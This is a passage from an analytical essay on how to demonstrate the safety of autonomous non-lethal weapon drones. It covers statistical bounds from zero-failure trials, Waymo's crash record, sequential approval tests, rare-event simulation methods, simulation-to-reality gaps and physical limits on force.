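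Engineers call this approach zero-failure testing, and it is well established in mechanical and electrical engineering. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that small numbers of runs are common where each run is expensive. A small number of runs can support only a modest claim. Good products can also easily fail the test. A drone with a true fatality probability of exactly one in a million per deployment would have only a 5% chance of completing three million deployments without a death. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true probability of about one in 28 million.

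### What one death does to the bound

A death does not end the calculation. If *k* deaths occur in *n* deployments, the exact 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* deployments out of *n*. This is the binomial form. When *p* is small and *n* is large, the Poisson form is almost identical and easier to use:

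Σ e^(−*np*) (*np*)^*i* / *i*! = 0.05

Solving it gives a value of *np* for each number of deaths:

| Deaths | *np* at the upper bound | Bound after 3 million deployments, per million | Deployments needed to claim 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 5.7 | 17.0 million |

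One death raises the bound by 58%. If it happened on the last day of a 30-year trial, the company would need about 17 more years of use to make the same claim. The company would also have a strong incentive to argue that something else had caused the death.

### Why engineers doubted that testing could be enough

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail in only one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in ten billion hours. Reaching the first failure would take more than a million years on average when testing one copy, and would still take 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

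Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models. Testers fix each bug as it appears, and the model extrapolates the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from six programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The most dangerous bugs tend to appear early, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

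Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that seldom receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would fall to 1.3 years. A drone's camera produces many images a second, but the drone seldom has to decide whether to fire, so simulated trials might test that decision faster.

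Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. Suppose the observer starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees a system run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

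The system therefore has only an even chance of repeating its clean record. After 10,000 drone deployments without a death, for example, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also cause no deaths, and only a 9% chance that the whole fleet will go a year without causing one.

Real observers usually know more than that before a trial, so these figures are too pessimistic for most products. But Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little a feasible test adds to what an observer already believes. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must believe before the test that it is close to a million. The IEC 61508 standard strongly recommends statistical testing of software at its highest safety level. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly ever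 demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers were safer.

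The software researcher Derek Jones questioned the calculation on a system-safety mailing list, asking why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Most airliners have been safe, but that record does not show whether a new type will be one of the rare exceptions. Jones is right that a big fleet gathers evidence quickly, but a weapon maker who relied on that evidence would have to deploy the big fleet before knowing whether it was safe.

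### Waymo's record

Waymo has since built the kind of driving record that Kalra and Paddock thought was out of reach for test fleets. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from the roughly 220 million Waymo had reported through the end of March. The June total is within 2% of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whereas average human drivers would have had 3.77 on the same mix of streets, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. That works out to about three such crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.9 per 100 million miles, still far below the human rate of about 21.

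Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent researchers found much the same in an earlier, smaller set of data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people normally report to the police. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate of these police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers.

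At least two people had died by June 2026 in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then killed the rider (Boing Boing, 2025). A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, when another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

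By these accounts, other drivers started all three crashes. If none of the deaths counts, the 95% upper bound for the 271.3 million miles is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate for 2013. If the two deaths before July 2026 count, the bound is 2.3, about twice the national rate. Counting them would be consistent with Waymo's own practice of including crashes regardless of fault. But it would be somewhat unfair to the company, because the national figures count a crash between two human drivers once but include the miles driven by both cars.

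Waymo's record does not yet show directly that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. That may change soon if the true difference is large. If the cars' real death rate were 80% below the 2013 national rate, a total of 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it was lower. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, it would reach that total in about a year and a half.

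Makers of non-lethal drones can't expect to gather data at that rate. Waymo's cars cover so many miles because millions of people want taxi rides, whereas a security drone deploys only when there seems to be an intruder.

### When the simple bound is wrong

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the deployments are independent, but deployments at one site share a layout and often the same people, so they are partly repeats of each other. Suppose that 1% of sites have a sheer drop beside the entrance, where the drone kills somebody in 3 of every 100 deployments, and that it never kills anyone elsewhere. Its average fatality probability is then 3 in 10,000. If a company tested it in 10,000 deployments at 10,000 different sites, the trial would finish without a death only 5% of the time, in line with the rule. If the company instead made 100 deployments at each of 100 sites, the trial would finish without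 a death 38% of the time, mostly because it would often include no site with a drop.

The trial also has to match the operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure for software applies only to a particular environment, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. If only 200 of the 10,000 deployments without a death were at night in heavy rain, the bound for those conditions alone is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. A company that later moved its drones to a rainier region could not rely on the overall figure of 3 in 10,000.

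Waymo's data have similar gaps. The human benchmark and the published comparison cover only surface streets, so they leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed construction lanes in 2026. The cities in the data get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways, and that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. Empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, though, because Waymo found about the same reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

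When deaths go unreported, the upper bound on the death rate rises in proportion. If investigators identified only half of the deaths a drone caused, a record of 10,000 deployments with no known death would support a bound of 6 deaths per 10,000 deployments instead of 3. Official statistics on police use of force have missed roughly half of deaths or more.

Driverless cars are under much stricter rules than security drones, but their data still have gaps. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not how many miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. The researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records, and they judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes on public roads were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report.

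### What a software update does to the record

The bound also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly, each software update creates a new system that has never been deployed. If the drone company updates its software every month, each version is deployed about 8,300 times. Even if nobody died in 30 years, the direct evidence about any single version would support a bound no lower than 3.6 in 10,000.

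Discarding the whole record after every update would be too strict, because most updates change a small part of the software and many remove a hazard. It would also give companies a reason to leave known faults alone. But the earlier record cannot simply carry over either. Littlewood and Strigini warn that in safety-critical software, a bad repair can do "unbounded" damage to reliability. Engineers would have to run the repaired software for a long time to be confident that the repair had not made it worse.

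Rare bad updates can use up the whole risk budget. Suppose that one update in 1,000 contains a fault that raises the fatality probability to one in 1,000 until the next update. This adds an average of one death per million deployments across all updates. To show that bad updates are that rare, the company would need a record of updates as well as deployments. According to a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Thirty years of good monthly updates would therefore leave a chance of about one in 362 that the next one was bad, which is nearly three times the one in 1,000 that the company needs to show.

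Waymo combines all its software releases in its safety figures. The company says that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, and that researchers often pool versions when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the programme has done so far, but it provides less evidence about the version Waymo will install next month. The company uses separate tests and acceptance criteria to decide whether to release each version.

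### Staged release and rules for stopping

If only use can provide full evidence, a regulator can at least make use grow slowly. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread release, together with "adaptive regulation", in which officials review results on a schedule and change the requirements as they learn.

A regulator could use the 3/*n* rule to decide how fast to expand a release. After *n* deployments without a death, the upper bound on the probability of a death per deployment is 3/*n*. Another *n*/3 deployments should then cause no more than one death on average, even if the true probability is as high as the bound. Each stage without a death therefore allows the total to grow by a third, and going from 1,000 deployments to three million would take 28 stages. If the regulator would accept an average of only 0.1 deaths per stage, the total could grow by about 3% at a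 time, and the same expansion would take more than 240 stages. The regulator would still need other evidence to allow the first 1,000 deployments.

The regulator should also set the rules for stopping a trial before it begins. Suppose a drone passes when the 95% bound on its probability of killing falls below one in a million. A drone whose true probability is exactly one in a million should pass only 5% of the time. If the company could extend the trial after each of the first three deaths, the drone would pass about 11% of the time. With unlimited extensions, it would almost certainly pass eventually.

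A sequential test avoids this by setting thresholds that remain valid however often someone checks the results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. It compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. Suppose the regulator wants to reject a drone that kills once in a million deployments 95% of the time, and to approve one that kills once in ten million 90% of the time. After *k* deaths in *n* deployments, the likelihood ratio in favour of the safer drone is

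0.1^*k* × e^(0.0000009 *n*)

The regulator approves the drone when the ratio reaches 18 and rejects it when the ratio falls to about 0.105. This means approval requires 3.2 million deployments with no death or 5.8 million with one. The regulator rejects the drone if there is a death in the first 57,000 deployments or a second death within the first 2.6 million.

The test detects a dangerous drone early, but it does not speed up the approval of a safe one. The illustrative drone would fail the test after an average of about 38,000 deployments, or less than five months of the fleet's use, and would usually have killed one person by then.

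### Counting head strikes as well as deaths

Less severe events happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued on the same mailing list that the RAND analysis should focus on crashes instead of deaths, because driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. In his view, about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions.

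For the drone, the obvious precursor is a head strike. In the illustrative chain, a head strike occurs once in every 1,000 deployments, and 2% of head strikes kill. A trial of 10,000 deployments would produce about ten head strikes. The 95% upper bound for ten events is 17, or 1.7 per 1,000 deployments. Multiplying that rate by 2% gives an upper bound of 34 deaths from head strikes per million deployments. Counting only deaths in the same trial would give a bound of 300 per million even if nobody died.

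The ninefold improvement comes entirely from the assumption that 2% of head strikes kill. If the real proportion were 10%, as it might be if the drones guarded a care home, the bound would be 170 per million. The count also leaves out deaths from falls and drone crashes. These need their own precursor counts, such as falls from a height and emergency landings near people.

The proportion of serious incidents that are fatal can also change when software replaces a person. Waymo's category of crashes with a serious injury or worse includes deaths, so its two fatal crashes before July 2026 should be among the roughly three crashes in that category. Among human drivers, fatal crashes are a much smaller proportion of the category. Three crashes are too few to establish a new proportion, but they are a reason not to estimate Waymo's deaths by multiplying its serious crashes by the human proportion.

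Investigators can learn from a single precursor as well as from the total number of them. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child survived, but the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, opened a case and published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A regulator could require an investigation and published findings for every head strike by a drone, and could suspend the fleet if the strikes became more common after an update.

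### Exposing the public to gather evidence

A trial in public puts people at risk so that others can learn how large the risk is, and unlike volunteers in a medical trial, the people at risk have not agreed to take part. If the drone's true fatality probability were one in a million, a trial of three million deployments would kill three people on average. If it were 31 in a million and nobody stopped the trial, about 93 people would die.

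Supporters of early release reply that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled the release of driverless cars under several assumptions and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Strigini notes that such arguments raise the question of whether it is ethical to transfer risk between present and future users.

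The reply depends on the new system being at least slightly safer than whatever it replaces, which is often what the trial is supposed to test. It also depends on the old system being dangerous. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so a safer car could prevent many deaths, but a drone that replaces a camera and a locked gate could prevent almost none.

A company can gather some of the evidence without giving the software control of the weapon. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers test-drove autonomous cars with a trained operator ready to take over, then worked out afterwards what the car would have done alone. A security company could let the software choose targets while a human pilot controlled the trigger, and record each shot the software would have fired. That would measure how often the software picks the wrong person, but not how people fall when hit. Human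 supervision doesn't remove the danger. According to NBC Bay Area, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel.

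## Estimating very rare deaths by simulation

Simulation can test millions of drone deployments without endangering anyone. In each run, a computer draws random conditions, such as the wind, the light and the way an intruder moves, and works out whether somebody would die. The proportion of runs that end in a death is an estimate of the fatality probability. This estimate can be wrong because there were too few runs or because the simulator doesn't match the real world. Extra runs reduce only the first kind of error.

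### Plain random simulation

The simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, draws conditions as often as they would occur in the field and counts the failures. If each of *N* independent runs has a probability *p* of ending in a death, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*) / (*Np*)) ≈ 1/√(*Np*)

Since *Np* is the expected number of deaths, an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated deaths. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the example of a failure probability of one in 10,000, which requires a million runs. A probability of one in a million requires 100 million runs, and the illustrative drone, which kills 31 people per million deployments, would require about 3.2 million.

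The formula doesn't depend on how many random quantities the simulator contains, and the method doesn't require guessing how failures happen. As Zuev notes, engineers therefore often use plain simulation to check more efficient methods.

Whether 100 million runs are feasible depends on how detailed the simulator is. At a tenth of a second per run, one computer would need about four months. But in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 936 hours on several cloud servers to simulate about 3,500 laps by a driverless car. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

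### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Suppose that a run *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in the field and *q*(*x*) in the altered simulation. Each death then counts with a weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *w*(*xᵢ*) *I*(*xᵢ*)

where *I* is 1 if the run ends in a death and 0 otherwise.

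Suppose a violent gust hits a drone as it fires in one deployment out of 10,000, and one such gust in 100 leads to a death. Gusts then kill one person per million deployments. An engineer makes gusts occur in half of the simulated runs, so each run with a gust has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 gusts would occur and cause about 100 deaths. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with an error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same accuracy.

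The method can underestimate the risk if the drone also kills in a way the engineer has not thought of. Suppose that in calm weather it kills two people per million deployments by shooting them off loading docks, making the true total three per million. The 10,000 calm runs have only a 2% chance of including such a death. In 98% of studies, the engineer would report about one death per million, a third of the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. In the other 2%, a single calm death would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate to about 101 per million. The method is right on average only because of these rare overestimates.

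*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves that this can happen even in a very simple case, where a normally distributed variable causes a failure when it is either very high or very low. If the altered simulation concentrates on the high values, the estimate settles near the probability of failure from high values alone, and the error calculated from the runs stays small. In a similar example in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), 1,000 runs almost certainly miss the second failure region, which makes the estimate about 46% too low.

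Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed the same problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, where they compared several methods on four simulated control systems. They gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated each test ten times. One of these, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly shifts the simulation towards the failures it has found so far. Their own method, SPAIS, also lets the disturbances depend on what the system is doing at that moment.

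| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, plain simulation | Average error, cross-entropy | Average error, SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum could fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were about 54% too low on average and varied little between the ten trials, so repeating the study would have given false reassurance.

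SPAIS did much better, but Delecki and colleagues could show this only because the failures were common enough to check by plain simulation. Their reference values came from 10 million such runs, which would include about 196 pendulum failures and give an error of about 7%. Similar accuracy for a failure probability of one in a billion would take about 200 billion runs.

An engineer can partly guard against a missed region by reporting results for ordinary conditions separately. In the gust example, applying the rule for real trials to 10,000 calm runs without a death gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 for calm weather, which is 300 times the headline estimate.

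*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* offers a stronger remedy. It learns a boundary that errs towards making the failure region too large, so poor learning makes the estimate too high instead of too low. However, its guarantee holds only if every condition more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This would not be true of range for a sponge round, because a longer range sends more shots towards the head, but beyond a certain distance the round falls to the ground before it reaches anyone.

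### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If *F*₁ is a fairly common event, *F*₂ is a rarer event within it, and so on down to the failure *F*ₘ, then

P(*F*ₘ) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ | *F*₁) × … × P(*F*ₘ | *F*ₘ₋₁)

Zuev uses coin flips as an example. The probability of getting twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but each step, one more head, has a probability of one half. In engineering, each step often has a probability of 0.1, so six steps have a combined probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

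To apply the method to head strikes, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary simulations and score each by how close a round came to somebody's head.
2. Keep the closest 100 and set a threshold just below their scores. The chance of passing this threshold is about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to the conditions of those 100 runs, and accept only changes that keep the score above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 runs above it. The rule for accepting changes also has to preserve the natural frequencies of the conditions.
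4. Keep the closest 100 of the new runs, set a higher threshold and repeat until the threshold is an actual head strike.

With six levels, this takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the error would be about 23%, and about 30,000 runs would reduce it to 10%. In practice the error is larger, because each new run is a modified copy of an earlier one. Plain simulation with 5,500 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of producing at least one failure.

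The score has to rise as a run approaches any kind of failure. A man who dies by falling off a loading dock may never have had a round near his head, so the engineer would discard that run at the first level. The engineer could include falls in the score, but only if someone had thought of them.

Newer algorithms combine the two approaches. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of altered distributions to cover several failure regions. In its numerical examples, the method was accurate for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. That is impressive for problems with many variables, but one in 100,000 is still ten times one in a million.

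### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or another aircraft's movements, and searches for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, to look for the most likely near-collisions. An extension searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. A drone company could use it to find new dangers after a software update.

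A search for failures does not by itself estimate their probability. Suppose the search finds a fatal sequence with a probability of one in a billion. If it is the only one, the probability of a fatality is also one in a billion, but if there are 10,000 others equally likely, the probability is about one in 100,000. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no fatal sequence exists, because the algorithm may have missed one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) therefore treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

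The search is still useful before importance sampling. If it had found the loading-dock deaths, the engineer could have simulated docks more often and weighted those runs to correct for the oversampling.

### Accelerated tests of driverless cars

The best-known demonstration of importance sampling for autonomous machines is by Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Nature, 2023). They trained the simulated cars around a driverless car to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments and drive normally otherwise. They then weighted each crash by how likely the manoeuvres would have been in normal traffic.

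In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In normal simulated traffic, the car crashed in about 1.6 of every ten million tests, and measuring that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests. With the trained traffic, the raw crash rate was about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, an average of 91,000 tests gave the same precision. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. On these tracks, 156 and 117 tests were enough, instead of an estimated 25 million and 21 million.

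Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from normal simulated traffic. The simulated traffic may still be unrealistic. The researchers mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work.

Some of the same researchers applied the approach to newer software in 2026. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated urban circuit and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The team also found faults it had not been looking for. One fault left the car stuck in a roundabout after it changed its path to avoid another vehicle, but only when the two were in particular positions. The developers then fixed this fault.

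This is good evidence that adversarial traffic finds bugs, but weaker evidence that the method can measure very rare events, because a crash every 330 miles is not rare. Plain simulation could measure such a rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles.

The team also checked its simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the team adjusted how often this happens to bring the simulated crashes closer to real crash statistics (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The close match therefore shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Drone developers are worse off because they have no comparable records of how people behave around an armed drone.

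### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value methods estimate the chance of an event from less extreme events of the same kind. Traffic researchers often measure time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed course. They fit a curve to the shortest times and extend it to zero, which represents a crash. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes two versions, one that uses the most extreme value in each block of time and one that uses every value beyond a threshold.

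These methods are attractive for new machines because they don't need crash records. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from data that autonomous vehicles had collected. According to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), extreme value methods have predicted crash frequencies more accurately than regression models.

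For a drone, a near miss could be a round that passes within 30 cm of somebody's head. If a fraction *r* of deployments include one, the threshold version gives the probability of a head strike per deployment as

*r* × (1 + 30*ξ*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* is a scale in centimetres, and *ξ* is a shape parameter that determines how quickly the curve falls. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *r* × e^(−30/*σ*).

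Suppose that 10,000 deployments include 100 near misses, so *r* is 1%, and that *σ* is 5 cm. If the best estimate of *ξ* is zero, its standard error with 100 near misses is about 0.1. Values from −0.2 to 0.2 are therefore all plausible, and they give very different answers:

| Shape *ξ* | Head strikes per million deployments |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 194 |

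At −0.2 the curve ends 5 cm short of the head, so a strike appears impossible. The same 100 near misses are compatible with both that result and a rate of nearly 200 strikes per million. More data would narrow the range, but the calculation would still depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the observed values.

The method fails altogether if strikes and near misses have different causes. Ordinary scatter produces many near misses for each strike, but a tracking fault that makes the system lock on to the head produces strikes with hardly any near misses, so a curve fitted to the scatter would not include those strikes. The curve also estimates only strikes, so estimating deaths requires a model of injury as well.

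### Injuries, crowds and sensors

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the gap between simulation and reality as any difference between a simulated observation or behaviour and its real counterpart. For non-lethal weapons, some of the largest differences are likely to be in what happens to people.

An error in the injury model carries over into the estimated death rate. Suppose that 10 million simulated deployments produce 10,000 head strikes, so the sampling error in the number of strikes is only 1%. If the model assumes that 2% of strikes kill but the true proportion is 10%, the estimate will be 20 deaths per million deployments when it should be 100. Another 100 million runs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the estimate.

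The error could be far larger than a factor of five, because the two dose-response curves compared earlier differed by a factor of 180 at a low dose. An engineer should therefore repeat the calculation with every plausible injury model and report the range of results. This takes little extra work, because the same simulated impacts can be reused.

Crowds are harder still, since a simulator can produce only the kinds of event its builders included. If simulated people walk around each other and never push, no number of runs will produce a deadly crush like the one at Kanjuruhan stadium. Adding pushing to the simulator requires data on how people react to pepper gel or a loud drone in a confined space, and nobody can ethically cause a panic to collect that data.

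For sensors, the most dangerous simplification is probably to treat errors as independent. Suppose a camera misses a bystander in 10% of frames, and the drone fires at an unsafe moment only after ten misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the bystander in any given ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if a smeared lens hides the bystander for a whole flight in one deployment out of 10,000, the true probability is about a million times higher. Liu and colleagues avoided simulating sensors by giving the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles, so their crash rate leaves out errors like the one in Baltimore County, where software mistook a crisp packet for a gun.

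### Paired physical and simulated tests

Engineers can measure part of the gap by running the same test in the simulator and in reality. For example, a drone could fire at a moving dummy on a test range while the simulator reproduces the positions, wind and light. Engineers can then use the differences between the paired results to correct a much larger set of simulated runs.

Suppose the simulator predicts a head strike in 1% of engagements, with enough runs to make the sampling error negligible. The engineer then stages 1,000 engagements with the dummy, and the simulator predicts a head strike in every engagement where one occurs. By the 3/*n* rule, the simulator misses a real head strike in at most 0.3% of engagements, at 95% confidence. The true rate is therefore at most 1.3%. If ten of the staged engagements produced head strikes, the physical tests alone would give a bound of 1.7%,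 so the simulator lowers the bound slightly.

Paired tests would hardly help with very rare events. If the simulator predicted a head strike in one engagement out of a million, the same 1,000 pairs still couldn't rule out that it missed strikes in up to 0.3% of engagements, 3,000 times the predicted rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million physical tests. Paired tests are therefore most useful for frequent intermediate results, such as where rounds land and how hard they hit.

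A simulator that looks less realistic can be more useful for this purpose if its errors are more consistent. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), one way of correcting simulated results works best when the difference between simulation and reality is nearly constant. For example, a simulator that always makes the impact 10% too weak is easier to correct than one that is right on average but sometimes makes it 50% too weak.

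Small paired studies can also make a simulator look better than it is. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared 20 simulated and 20 real scores for each robot task and condition, and counted the simulator as consistent with reality if the 95% interval for the difference included zero. If each trial were scored pass or fail, a robot that succeeded in 15 simulated trials and 10 real ones would meet that test, despite a 25-percentage-point gap. A safety study should instead set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole interval to lie within it.

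*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) goes further and bounds the gap between simulation and reality across all the states a system can be in, with a stated probability. Each part of the system's motion has its own bound, and the chances of error add up. If a drone's motion has 12 parts and each bound holds with 99% probability, the probability that all 12 hold is only guaranteed to be at least 88%. Even a perfect bound on the drone's motion would not show whether a person survives the impact, and a test on a dummy can't supply that real outcome to pair with the simulated one.

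## Proofs about software and physical limits on force

Trials and simulations cover only situations that somebody thought to test. A physical limit on a weapon's force also holds in situations nobody has thought of, and a mathematical proof can cover every input a program could receive. Engineers can use both to rule out particular ways of killing someone, but neither gives the probability that the whole system will kill someone.

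### Limits that hold whatever the software does

A launcher that stores only enough compressed gas for a slow shot can't fire a fast one, even if its software is faulty or somebody has hacked it. Designers can also make the projectile softer, load only two rounds, or fill a canister with so little irritant that emptying it into a small room would not produce a dangerous concentration. A separate timer circuit could cut a Taser's current after 15 seconds, the limit on continuous shocks that the National Institute of Justice panel recommended to officers.

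Such limits usually apply to one machine at a time. If five drones emptied their canisters into the same classroom, the concentration could be five times what the designer intended.

Limiting the force of the weapon also doesn't make the platform carrying it any less dangerous. A 30-gram projectile at 60 metres a second carries ½ × 0.03 × 60², or 54 joules. If a 2-kilogram drone loses power at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground with 2 × 9.81 × 30, or nearly 590 joules, ignoring air resistance. That is about 11 times as much energy, although the drone would spread it over a larger area. To reduce the drone's impact to 54 joules, engineers would have to keep it below 2.8 metres, cut its weight to about 180 grams, or fit a parachute that slowed it to 7.3 metres a second.

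A minimum range is harder to build in, because the machine has to measure the distance. For example, a laser dazzler, which temporarily overwhelms a person's sight, can damage the eye close to the source. The American limit for a quarter-second exposure is about 2.5 milliwatts per square centimetre, so a 200-milliwatt beam has to spread to about 10 centimetres across before it is safe. If the beam widens by 5 millimetres per metre, it reaches that width at about 20 metres. A beam with a quarter of the power would be safe from about 10 metres.

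Laser Focus World's *Laser dazzlers are deployed* describes a 200-milliwatt dazzler whose rangefinder checks for people in or near the hazardous zone. If it detects someone, the system reduces the laser's power to a level that is safe at that distance. The US Marine Corps has fielded a dazzler that also reduces its power automatically, according to *Ocular Interrupters*, a fact sheet from JIFCO, the US military's non-lethal weapons office.

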